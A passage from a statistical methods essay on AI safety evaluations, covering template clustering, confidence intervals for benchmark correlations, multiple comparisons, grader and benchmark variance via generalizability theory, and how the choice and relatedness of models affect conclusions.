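1. Fix the mix of subjects and difficulty levels. Then label each item with the source that can still vary, such as its template or the original prompt behind it.
2. Estimate ρ and the variances from data outside the evaluation. Earlier systems' results for each item are enough if they exist. Otherwise, run a pilot with several items from each of at least 15 sources, and keep those sources out of the main evaluation.
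3. Use the full formula to predict the standard deviation for each affordable combination of sources and items, and choose one that meets the target.
4. Afterwards, report the ordinary interval widened by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ).

Qiu gives the example of a team that can run 100 GSM-Symbolic problems and wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points. The formula predicts 2.6 points with 100 templates, 3.9 with 50, 6.4 with 20 and 9.1 with 10, so the team needs about 50 templates. If it had only 20, doubling the number of problems per template from five to ten would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

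The design effect formula fits any grouping that explains some variance. When Qiu grouped MATH-500 problems by subject and difficulty, the formula predicted the spread fairly well (a predicted ratio of 3.14 against a measured 2.87). But the spread came from changes in the mix of problems between draws, and it disappeared when the mix was held constant. For a safety benchmark, this means fixing the share of each hazard category in advance and treating templates within a category as the clusters.

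A pilot to estimate ρ can take more model calls than it saves. The GSM-Symbolic pilot took 2,560 calls, compared with 1,600 for one evaluation, so it is worthwhile only if a team reuses the estimate. The same estimate can't be used for every model, because ρ ranged from about 0.007 to 0.073 across the SWE-bench systems. The GSM-Symbolic results come from a single model.

Qiu also scored problems as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, which resembles counting a prompt as failed if any response is unsafe. Under this scoring, the widened intervals had only 85% coverage with 20 templates and 76% with ten, and Qiu advises labelling such intervals as uncalibrated. The standard deviations above are for one model's score, and comparisons between models are also noisy. Qiu warns that differences of 10 points or more between systems can be noise when the problems come from ten templates. This is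 clearly true if each system gets its own ten templates, because the difference then has a standard deviation of about 13 points. The noise is smaller if all systems answer the same problems, because part of the template effect cancels.

### How many models a correlation needs

Researchers often support a new benchmark by showing that it ranks models much as an established one does. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) tested how much this agreement depends on which models are compared. They collected results for over 200 models on more than 40 benchmarks, drew random sets of models, and recomputed the agreement between benchmarks (τ) for each set. With the smallest sets, the standard deviation of τ across sets approached 0.25. Between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, τ ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99.

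Perlitz and colleagues recommend at least ten models, preferably more, chosen at random from the full range of sizes, designs and training methods. Choosing models this way reduced the standard deviation of the scores for agreement between benchmarks from 0.31 to 0.20. It fell to 0.10 when they also used the average of several benchmarks as the reference and judged each result against the agreement typical of other benchmarks. They add that agreement is usually lower among models of similar ability.

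With ten models, the worst instability is gone, but the confidence interval for a correlation is still very wide. The usual method for calculating a 95% interval converts the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(M − 3), where M is the number of models, and converts the two limits back to correlations. For an observed correlation of 0.7, the intervals are as follows.

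| Models | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.48 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

A correlation of 0.7 between capability and unsafe rate in the invented panel would be evidence of a positive relationship, but that relationship could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect. Even a panel of 30 models would be too small to distinguish a moderate relationship from a strong one. The formula also assumes that the models are independent draws, but several versions of one model provide less information than the same number of unrelated models.

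The number of items does not appear in the formula, but it has a small indirect effect because chance errors in the unsafe rates pull the measured correlation toward zero. With 300 items per model, a true correlation of 0.7 would be measured as about 0.68 on average, if the capability scores are exact. Unlimited items would remove this 0.02 gap but leave the interval almost as wide.

To detect a correlation with 80% probability, a study needs about 14 models if the true correlation is 0.7, about 29 if it is 0.5 and about 85 if it is 0.3. With ten models, an observed correlation has to reach 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. Ten-model studies that find a significant correlation will therefore tend to overstate it unless the true correlation is very strong.

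Across the benchmarks that Perlitz and colleagues compared, Kendall's τ was typically about 0.2 lower than the ordinary (Pearson) correlation for the same data. A cutoff such as 0.7 is therefore much stricter for τ, but some researchers apply the same cutoff to both.

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, followed the ten-model advice in a field closer to safety. They ran nine tests of persuasion and manipulation on the same fifteen models and compared the rankings. The eight tests with reliable scores averaged a rank correlation of only 0.25 with one another. They calculate that with fifteen models, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. That is precise enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none, but for any single pair of tests, an observed correlation of 0.25 would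 be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7.

The average of 0.25 is more informative because it covers 28 pairs of tests, but all 28 use the same fifteen models, so it is less precise than an average from 28 separate studies would be. Dementaviciute and colleagues therefore estimated the uncertainty from items by resampling the items, and the uncertainty from models by leaving out one model at a time. They also split each test's items in half and checked how consistently the two halves ranked the models. They consider sampling noise unlikely to explain the weak agreement between tests.

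Very high correlations in small panels should also be reported with an interval. *RehearsalBench* (2026) ranks 12 models by how well they predict the effects of changes at a company, and compares this ranking with one based on 33 real changes. The rank correlation was 0.92, but its 95% bootstrap interval reached down to 0.50. The correlation stayed at or above 0.90 when any one model was left out. This check can show that no single model produced the result, but it always keeps 11 of the 12 models, so it is only weak evidence of what the correlation would be with another 12. Leaving out one of the four sources of real changes lowered the correlation to 0.73.

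### Forty-five comparisons at once

A ranking of ten named models avoids the problem of sampling models, but it contains 45 pairwise comparisons. Suppose all ten models in the invented panel had the same true unsafe rate of 20%. With 300 shared items and a correlation of 0.5 between any two models' scores, the highest and lowest observed rates would differ by about 5 points on average. A gap of 4.2 points is significant for two models chosen in advance, so a researcher who tested the highest and lowest models as if they had been chosen in advance would often find a difference that does not exist.

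The Bonferroni correction, the earlier remedy of dividing the 5% by 45, raises the required gap from 1.96 to 3.26 standard errors. In the invented panel, the required gap rises from 4.2 to 6.9 points.

| Items | One pair chosen in advance | One chosen model against the other nine | All 45 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.2 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| 300 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 3,000 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

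These are the smallest significant differences in percentage points, using the standard error for models A and B. If the ten true rates vary by 10 points, about 35 of the 45 pairs would differ by more than 4.2 points in a typical study with 300 items, and about 28 would differ by more than 6.9. If the rates vary by 5 points, about 26 and 16 pairs would. A developer who only wants to compare its own model with nine competitors can say so in advance and use a smaller correction for multiple comparisons.

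Critics of the Bonferroni correction object that it misses real differences, and in a safety study, missing a dangerous model may be worse than raising a false alarm. Holm's method partly addresses this objection. It tests the smallest p-value at the Bonferroni level and, each time a difference passes, tests the next smallest at a slightly less strict level. It protects equally well against false differences and never finds fewer real ones. A regulator screening for models to examine further could reasonably skip correction altogether, as long as nobody presents the result as an established ranking.

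Many readers instead check whether the models' separate confidence intervals overlap. For the invented pair, this is even stricter than the Bonferroni correction, since the intervals stop overlapping only when the rates differ by about 8.2 points. It also doesn't account for the models answering the same items. In *JevBench*, 153 of 210 pairs of models had intervals that did not overlap, while a paired bootstrap separated 172. With 210 tests at the 5% level, though, about ten false differences would appear if all the models were equal.

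Models next to each other in a ranking are the hardest to separate. If ten true rates vary by 10 points, neighbours in the middle of the ranking are about 2.5 points apart on average. Even with 3,000 items, a true gap of that size would pass the corrected threshold in about two-thirds of studies. For a similar reason, Jin and colleagues describe their results as tiers and advise against reading their full table as an exact order. They estimate that 899 questions cannot resolve gaps below about 2 points. Their second tier has nine models with accuracies between 38% and 45%, and every gap between neighbours is smaller than 2 points.

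## Variance decompositions: graders, benchmarks and test conditions

Redrawing items shows how a ranking might change with other items, but every redraw keeps the same grader, benchmark and way of running the models. Changing any of these could also change the ranking. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational tests, provides a way to estimate how much each choice matters. A model's unsafe rate depends partly on the items and the grader, just as a pupil's mark depends partly on the questions and the examiner.

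To apply the theory, researchers have every grader score every model on every item. They estimate how much of the variance comes from models, items, graders and their interactions. An interaction is a pattern specific to a combination, such as a grader being unusually lenient with one model. Researchers then use these estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with different numbers of items and graders.

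### The generalizability coefficient

The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance in observed scores that reflects lasting differences between models:

coefficient = σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_error)

Here σ²_error covers only errors that can change how the models compare. An item that draws unsafe responses from every model, or a grader that is strict with every model, shifts all the scores alike, so its effect cancels out. A coefficient near 1 means that new items and graders would hardly change the differences between models, while one near 0 means that the observed differences come almost entirely from the choice of items and graders. Researchers conventionally aim for at least 0.8.

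In the invented panel, σ²_model is 0.01. A single response has a variance of about 0.16, and if any two models' scores correlate at 0.5, half of that variance is item difficulty, which cancels when models are compared on the same items. Averaging the remaining 0.08 over 300 items gives an error variance of 0.00027 and a coefficient of 0.97. With 40 items, the coefficient would be 0.83.

These figures include no grader error. Suppose each grader is too lenient with some models and too strict with others, so that its errors in the models' unsafe rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With one grader, this adds 0.0025 to the error variance. Averaging two graders' results halves that amount.

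| Items | 1 grader | 2 graders | 5 graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 300 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 3,000 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

With 300 items, adding a second grader raises the coefficient more than adding any number of items would. The 95% margin for the comparison of models A and B follows the same pattern. It is ±4.2 points when only items and responses can vary, and ±14.5 points when the grader can vary too. Using 3,000 items would reduce the wider margin only to ±13.9, while adding a second grader on the original 300 items would reduce it to ±10.7.

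As with fixed and sampled panels of models, the wider margin applies only if the conclusion is meant to hold for other graders. If a regulator's rules specify one grader and a company wants to know which model does better under those rules, that grader's scoring tendencies are part of what is being measured, and ±4.2 is the right margin.

### How one grader limits reliability

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, an unreviewed preprint, measured these interactions from about 350,000 judgments. Nine AI graders scored answers from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5. A system here is one of 14 models combined with one of three prompt configurations. With n_i items, n_j graders and n_r repeated gradings of each answer, the error variance is

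σ²_error = σ²_system×item/n_i + σ²_system×grader/n_j + σ²_system×item×grader/(n_i n_j) + σ²_residual/(n_i n_j n_r)

Now set n_j to 1 and let the number of items grow without limit. Three of the four terms have n_i in the denominator and shrink to zero. The system-by-grader term does not, so the coefficient can never exceed

σ²_system / (σ²_system + σ²_system×grader)

A grader that scores one system's style too generously will do the same on new items, so adding items makes the estimate more precise without reducing the grader's bias.

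On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the variance between systems was 0.044, and Anand's results imply a system-by-grader variance of about 0.029. Adding items therefore cannot raise the between-system share of variance above 0.044/(0.044 + 0.029), or 0.60. Using the benchmark's full 80 items instead of 30 would reduce the other error terms from about 0.022 to 0.008, but it would not reduce the 0.029.

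The limit depends heavily on which graders are counted. Anand included three of the nine graders for testing: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of a grader already in the set, run through another provider. Anand treats the other six, all current models, as the main set.

| Items from | Limit with nine graders | Limit with six current graders | Graders needed for 0.8 with 30 items (nine / six) |
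|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 / 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 / 1 |
| A set chosen to separate systems | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 / 1 |

The last two columns, limits and graders, assume the same 0-to-5 scoring instructions, and the last column also assumes that each answer is graded three times. The estimated limit for a single current grader on MT-Bench is 0.798, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.87. Anand concludes that such a grader cannot reach 0.8 however many items it scores, but the interval is too wide to establish this. The algebra implies that a limit exists regardless of these estimates.

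The number of items needed rises steeply as the coefficient approaches its limit. In the invented panel with one grader, a coefficient of 0.75 requires 96 items, 0.78 requires 250, and 0.799 requires about 5,100. Anand found the same pattern after switching to MT-Bench's own grading instructions. A coefficient of 0.75 required either two graders with 30 items or one grader with 77, and 0.78 required either three graders with 30 items or one with 209.

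Switching to MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and give the grader reference answers for some questions, also helped. On the same systems, items and eight graders, the switch raised the limit from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of graders needed for 0.8 from 18 to 3. (It is a coincidence that this limit is also 0.798.) Better instructions cost less than extra graders, so a researcher could reasonably try them first.

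Asking graders to compare two answers, instead of scoring each separately, raised the limit to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000. This estimate comes from only 11 systems, each compared with the same baseline model. The graders also had to make every comparison in both orders, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

One grader may be unable to detect small differences even when the limit is near 1. The coefficient compares error with the spread between systems, and these systems differed widely, winning between 10% and 87% of their comparisons. The difference between two systems' win rates had to reach 19.1 points with 30 items, or 10.1 points with 500, to exceed 1.96 standard errors. In the invented panel, reducing the spread between models from 10 points to 5 would lower the one-grader limit from 0.80 to 0.50, even though the grader would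 be just as accurate.

We don't know how well these numbers apply to safety, because Anand measured the general quality of answers. Most safety graders also judge one response at a time, which was the less reliable method in Anand's study. But they usually choose between two labels under a written policy, which may leave less room for disagreement than a quality score. The data are also less varied than the count of 42 systems suggests. When Anand compared the 14 models instead of the 42 systems, the MT-Bench limit with nine graders fell from 0.600 to 0.404.

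The limit also applies to human graders. On an older test of news summaries, the grader interaction variance was 0.34 times the variance between systems for human experts and 0.07 to 0.13 times for AI graders. That implies a limit of about 0.75 with one expert and about 0.9 with one AI grader. This comparison rests on only one test, and Anand thinks it probably makes the AI graders look better than they are.

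Extra graders help only if their errors differ. In a separate set of five open-weight graders, models from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as models from the same family. Running the same grader through two providers produced at most 5% of the disagreement found between different graders, so the second run hardly counts as another grader. Averaging also cannot remove an error that all graders share. On the news summaries, moving from one grader and 10 items to nine graders and 50 items raised the coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959, but the ranking's agreement with human experts (Kendall's τ) rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

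### Benchmarks and scaffolds

A benchmark can limit reliability in the same way a grader can. If a model resists bias well but often flatters its users, its place in a safety ranking depends on whether the researcher tests for bias or flattery, and adding more items from the same benchmark will not change that.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and appropriate refusal. Each model ran directly and inside three scaffolds, programs that organise a model's work. One scaffold let the model reason in steps with simple tools, another added a critic, and the third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts and combined the answers. The analysis covers 60,112 responses.

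| Source | Share of variance in single responses |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 77.6% |

Benchmarks account for 15.1% of the variance because some are harder to pass than others. When run directly, the models gave truthful answers 83.5% of the time but resisted sycophancy only 33.8% of the time. This difference does not by itself make a ranking unreliable, because it cancels when every model takes the same tests. The model-by-benchmark interaction, however, can reorder the models, and at 1.9% it is slightly larger than the 1.5% for models themselves.

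The 0.5% share for scaffolds also makes their effect look smaller than it is. The safe rate was 68.6% with map-reduce and between 75% and 76% with the other three ways of running the models. Map-reduce's 7.3-point reduction accounts for only about 0.5% of the variance because individual safe-or-unsafe responses vary so much. Averaging across models also hides opposite effects. For example, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy test by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

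Much of the map-reduce effect may come from the test format, because the scaffold usually passed on parts of a multiple-choice question without the answer options. In a separate comparison of 220 matched questions, five models scored higher on the safety tests when they answered in their own words, by 4.8 points for bias and 19.6 for sycophancy. The models' ranking could also change with the format. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best on multiple-choice questions, while Opus 4.6 did best on open-ended ones. The scoring method changed with the format and may explain part of these differences, but adding more multiple-choice questions would not have revealed them either way.

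### Why five models cannot settle the reliability of a safety score

Gringras also estimated how reliably a single overall safety score, averaged over the benchmarks and scaffolds, separates the models. The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. This analysis used five models because the sixth, Gemini 3 Pro, had no valid sycophancy results.

| Analysis | Coefficient | 95% interval | Benchmarks needed for 0.8 |
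|---|---|---|---|
| Five models with complete data | 0.251 | 0.000 to 0.879 | About 48 |
| Without the sycophancy benchmark | 0.58 | 0.00 to 0.87 | About 9 |
| Six models, with a method that allows missing data | 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.89 | About 27 |
| Data before exclusions | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.75 | No number is enough |

The last column extrapolates from each estimate, assuming that all the error comes from the choice of benchmarks. Gringras's own projection from the main estimate, for 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, is 0.51. Depending on the analysis, a reliable overall score might need nine benchmarks or be impossible to obtain.

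An earlier version of the study had six models and reported a coefficient of 0.000. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an online post about that version, Gringras concluded that no overall safety score built from these benchmarks would have any reliability. The 2,000 sycophancy responses recorded for Gemini 3 Pro later turned out to have come from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the earlier data, "Gemini" came second on the bias test and last on sycophancy, and reversals like this lower the coefficient. Removing those responses, along with about 700 others, left five models with complete data and raised the estimate to 0.251. The earlier interval reached 0.752, so it did not support the claim of zero reliability. The revised paper says that the data cannot distinguish zero from 0.88, and still advises against basing deployment decisions on one overall score.

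The interval is so wide because the coefficient depends on how much models differ in general, and five models give only four independent deviations from their mean. Another reason is that researchers estimate σ²_model by subtracting the variance that the interactions would produce by chance from the observed variance between the models' averages. When the two amounts are similar, a small change in either can change the estimate's sign, and a negative estimate counts as zero. The estimate was −0.00034 in the earlier version and 0.00069 in the revised one. The revised estimate would mean that lasting differences between models have a standard deviation of only 2.6 points, compared with 4.5 points for the error.

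More responses would hardly narrow the interval, since 60,112 still left it wide. A standard formula for this kind of coefficient, applied to each model's averages on the four benchmarks, gives an interval from 0 to about 0.91, close to Gringras's bootstrap result. With 30 independent models and the same estimate, the upper end would fall to about 0.6. That could rule out a highly reliable overall score on these four benchmarks, but not a completely unreliable one.

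Capability leaderboards offer far larger panels. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) applied generalizability theory to more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The submitter's identity explained about 9% of the variance relevant to rankings, more than the model's architecture did. They warn that many entries are not independent because they are modified copies of a few base models. No comparable collection of safety results seems to exist.

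### Safety graders and the wording of the policy

Three of Gringras's four benchmarks have answer keys, so a program can score them. An AI grader scored the fourth, the refusal benchmark. GPT-5.2 rescored 50 responses from each benchmark. Its agreement with the original scores, measured by Cohen's κ (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was above 0.92 for bias and truthfulness, 0.78 for sycophancy and only 0.49 for refusals.

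A grader's verdicts can also change when a researcher rewords its instructions. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked AI graders to judge records of AI agents' actions against a safety policy. They then reworded the policy, and three people all had to agree that each new version meant the same as the original. To separate the effect of wording from randomness, they also ran the original prompt three times and subtracted the rate at which verdicts differed between those runs from the rate at which they changed after rewording.

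| Grader | Verdicts changed by rewording, beyond rerun noise | Rerun noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.8% | 6.3% |

The effect was statistically significant for DeepSeek, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash. Some kinds of rewording had larger effects than average. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond rerun noise, and restructuring sentences changed 10.4% of Gemini Flash's. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model among the five, changed its verdicts no more often after rewording than between identical runs. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", partly because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear-cut cases with an equivalent policy, but those changes could be ordinary randomness.

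The graders tested by Weng and colleagues follow the policy's content, with some additional error from its wording. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, at least four times as many as rewording did for any grader. These results do not support the paper's claim that graders react about as strongly to meaningless rewording as to real changes in the policy.

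Such an error is large enough to matter in a close comparison. If 3.6% of the verdicts on 300 items (about 11) all changed in the same direction, a model's unsafe rate would move by 3.6 points, nearly as much as the ±4.2-point margin for models A and B. The shift would cancel if it affected both models equally, and it would be smaller if verdicts changed in both directions. Weng and colleagues did not compare tested models, so their results don't show how much would cancel. In the HarmBench study described earlier, different instructions to the grader changed the order of models in the middle of the ranking, which suggests that some of the shift would not cancel.

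Researchers also can't solve the problem by finding one stable grader and using it everywhere, because GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the four smaller graders under the main policy and the most affected under another. Different graders tended to change their verdicts on different cases, which suggests that averaging several would reduce the error. Another option is to grade each response under several equivalent wordings and average the results.

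### What to add for each kind of error

| Source of error | What reduces it | What leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Which items the study used | More independent items | More graders |
| Randomness in the responses | More items, or repeated responses | More graders |
| Which models the study used, for claims about a wider group | More independent models | More items |
| A grader's leaning toward or against one model | More graders, preferably from different developers | More items |
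| A grader's leaning toward or against a whole group of models | More graders | More items or models |
| Sensitivity to the wording of the policy | Several equivalent wordings | More items graded under one wording |
| Models being safer in some respects than in others | More benchmarks | More items from the same benchmark |
| Effects of the answer format or scaffold | Testing in several formats or scaffolds | More items in one format |

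In a comparison of frontier and smaller models, some of these errors average out across models. If the grader's bias varied across models with a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin for the group gap in the invented panel would rise from ±14.9 points to about ±16.6. An ordinary t-interval already includes this increase, because the variation in bias adds to the observed spread between models. It does not account for bias shared by a whole group. For example, if the frontier models all refuse in a similar style and the grader often mistakes that style for compliance, their measured unsafe rates all rise. Testing more frontier models would then narrow the interval without removing the shared bias.

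A second grader is often the cheapest addition, since it can score stored responses without new calls to the tested models. For MT-Bench, Anand calculates that the best split is 30 items with four graders for a budget of 120 gradings per system, and 108 items with ten graders for 1,080, so a larger budget should go toward more of both. Having each grader score each answer once was best at every budget. These splits come from quality scores on one benchmark, so a safety study would need its own estimate of the grader interaction. It could get one by having two or three graders score a few dozen items for every model.

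## How the choice of models changes the conclusion

In the invented panel, someone chose ten models and then decided which five to call frontier. Other reasonable choices could change the size or even the sign of the gap between the two groups, with the same items and the same grader. Rescoring the stored responses with a second grader doesn't test the choice of models, because the responses still come from the same ten.

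### What counts as a frontier model

A model can count as "frontier" because it belongs to its developer's most expensive tier, has many parameters (the values a model learns in training), scores high on a capability index, or was released recently. Many models meet all four definitions, but others meet only some, so their group depends on the definition used.

GPT-5 mini, for example, could be classed as either a small model or a frontier model. OpenAI released it in August 2025 as a cheaper, smaller version of GPT-5, so it belongs with the smaller models by price tier but with the frontier models by release date. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. GPT-5 mini scored 142.0 on this index, about the same as o1, an OpenAI model that had led it at the start of that year. GPT-5 mini can't be classified by parameter count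 because OpenAI has not published one.

Parameter counts are often missing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models and had counts for the open ones, but not consistently for the proprietary ones. Other models have two relevant counts. Qwen3 235B A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses only about 22 billion at a time, so it could count as larger or smaller than a conventional model with 100 billion.

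Capability scores depend on how long a model reasons before it answers, so Epoch AI lists a reasoning setting such as "medium" or "high" with its scores. Scores also depend on the version of the index, so a fixed cutoff score can select different models before and after a revision. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes another capability index, revised it in September 2026, eight months after launching the previous major version. The revision gave more weight to private test questions, and Artificial Analysis described the GPQA Diamond science questions as saturated.

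The label "frontier model" also goes out of date quickly. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and its 2026 count, with a median time in first place of about seven weeks. A safety study can easily take longer than that from its first test to publication. A model that loses first place is still highly capable, so membership of the top five changes more slowly. But readers can't tell which models a claim about "frontier models" covers unless the study defines the term and gives the date when it applied the definition.

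Putting models in the wrong group tends to hide a real difference between the groups. Suppose the true gap in the invented panel is 10 points, and a different definition swaps one frontier model with one smaller model. The expected gap falls to 6 points, or to 2 if two pairs are swapped.

### What else differs between the groups

Even when the groups are clearly defined, the gap between frontier and smaller models does not measure the effect of size alone. The two groups often come from different developers, which train models for safety in different ways. Frontier models are also more likely to reason at length before answering and less likely to have published weights, the files that let anyone run a model.

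Safety scores can differ greatly between developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists scores for one model from each of eight developers, ranging from 0.40 for xAI's Grok-4 to 0.93 for OpenAI's GPT-5, where 1 is best. Their standard deviation is about 0.19, or 19 points on a 100-point scale. That is nearly twice the variation within a group of the invented panel, even though most of the eight models are large. Because the table includes only one model per developer, it cannot show how much of the variation comes from the developer and how much from the particular model.

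In the same table, the gap between open and closed models depends heavily on one model. The four models with closed weights average 0.74 and the four with open weights average 0.63, a gap of 11 points. Without Grok-4, the closed models average 0.86 and the gap doubles to 22 points. Neither gap measures the effect of publishing the weights, because each of the eight developers also made its own choices about data and safety training.

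Researchers can use regression to adjust for such traits, but a panel of ten models provides little data for the adjustment. Suppose four of the five frontier models are closed and four of the five smaller ones are open. To separate the effect of being a frontier model from the effect of access, the regression relies heavily on the two exceptions. The margin of error for the group gap grows from ±14.9 points to about ±19, even if access has no effect. If every frontier model is closed and every smaller one is open, no regression can separate the two effects.

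The effect of reasoning mode is easier to isolate than the effect of size, because researchers can often run the same model with and without extended reasoning. The closest equivalent for size is a set of models that one developer trained at several sizes, using the same data and safety methods. Differences within such a set are better evidence about scale, but only for models trained that way.

### Models from the same developer

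Models from one developer often share training data, safety policies and sometimes a base model, so they are not independent draws from the population of models. Kim and colleagues looked for this dependence by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. Among 349 open models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

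On the Hugging Face data, having the same developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6 points. On the HELM data, having the same developer raised it by 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more than the developer. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts agreement of about 74%. In a third data set, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

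Models listed under different developers can also be related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Other studies have found strong dependence between the errors of models from different developers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

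Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, emphasise the differences instead. Pairs of models with accuracies above 60% on MMLU-Pro gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. Two independent models with 70% accuracy would differ on about half of a set of ten-option questions. Strong models therefore resemble one another more than independent ones would, but they are far from interchangeable. When Yang and Wang had eight models grade the essays from a trial of a school literacy programme, the estimated effect of the programme ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 across the models, compared with 0.44 from human graders.

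When two models tend to agree on single items because some items are harder than others, that shared difficulty cancels in a comparison of their scores. But if two models from one developer have similar overall unsafe rates, the second adds little information about models in general, however many items both answer.

Researchers can check the item-level dependence in their own results. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases where at least one of them is wrong. It compares this share with the share expected from the two models' error rates and from how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. With safe-or-unsafe grading, all unsafe responses count as the same wrong answer, so the expected share depends only on the error rates. For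 two independent models with unsafe rates of 20%, the share would be 11%. With the item-level correlation of 0.5 assumed for the invented panel, it would be 43%.

For overall scores, the design effect applies again, now with families of models as the clusters. Suppose the ten models in the invented panel come from five developers with two models each, and the true unsafe rates of two models from one developer have a correlation of 0.6. For estimating the panel average, the ten models carry as much information as

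10 / (1 + (2 − 1) × 0.6) = 6.3

independent ones. The standard error of the average rises from 3.2 to 4.1 points. A third model from each developer would bring the panel to fifteen models but only 6.8 independent ones. Even unlimited models from the same five developers could not raise the number above 8.3, whereas ten models from ten unrelated developers would count as ten.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied 53 models from 31 families. To account for the dependence between models in the same family, they resampled whole families when they computed confidence intervals for the correlations between benchmarks. Five families would be too few for this method.

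### One frontier and one smaller model from each family

Similarity within families makes a panel average less precise, but it can make the estimated gap between frontier and smaller models more precise. If each of the five developers supplies one model of each kind, a researcher can subtract the smaller model's unsafe rate from the frontier model's within each family. This cancels whatever the two models share, just as comparing two models on the same items cancels item difficulty.

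With a within-family correlation ρ, the variance of the average difference over F families is

(2σ²_model(1 − ρ) + 2σ²_within/n) / F

For the invented panel with ρ = 0.6, this variance is (0.008 + 0.001)/5, or 0.0018, so the standard error is 4.2 points instead of 6.5. Estimating the spread from only five differences raises the cutoff from 2.31 to 2.78 standard errors, but the 95% margin still falls from about ±15 points to about ±12. The smallest gap the study would detect with 80% probability falls from about 21 points to about 16.

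| Within-family correlation | 95% margin with 5 families | 95% margin with 10 families |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±18.0 | ±10.4 |
| 0.3 | ±15.2 | ±8.8 |
| 0.6 | ±11.8 | ±6.8 |
| 0.9 | ±6.8 | ±3.9 |

With unrelated models, the margin of error would be ±14.9 points for five per group and ±9.6 for ten. Pairing five families therefore helps only if the correlation is above about one-third. Below that, the higher cutoff widens the margin more than the cancellation narrows it.

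Related models in the same group increase the standard error of the gap between groups. If each group of five contains two pairs of related models and one unrelated model, the standard error rises from 6.5 to 7.8 points. An ordinary t-test on the ten rates would not show this increase, because it treats every model as independent.

Pairing also changes the question to whether developers' larger models are safer than their own smaller ones, and it leaves out every developer with only one kind of model. It controls for differences between developers, such as a stricter policy on refusals, but not for other differences between the two models in a pair, which may have different release dates or reasoning settings.

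### Panels with a narrow range of capability

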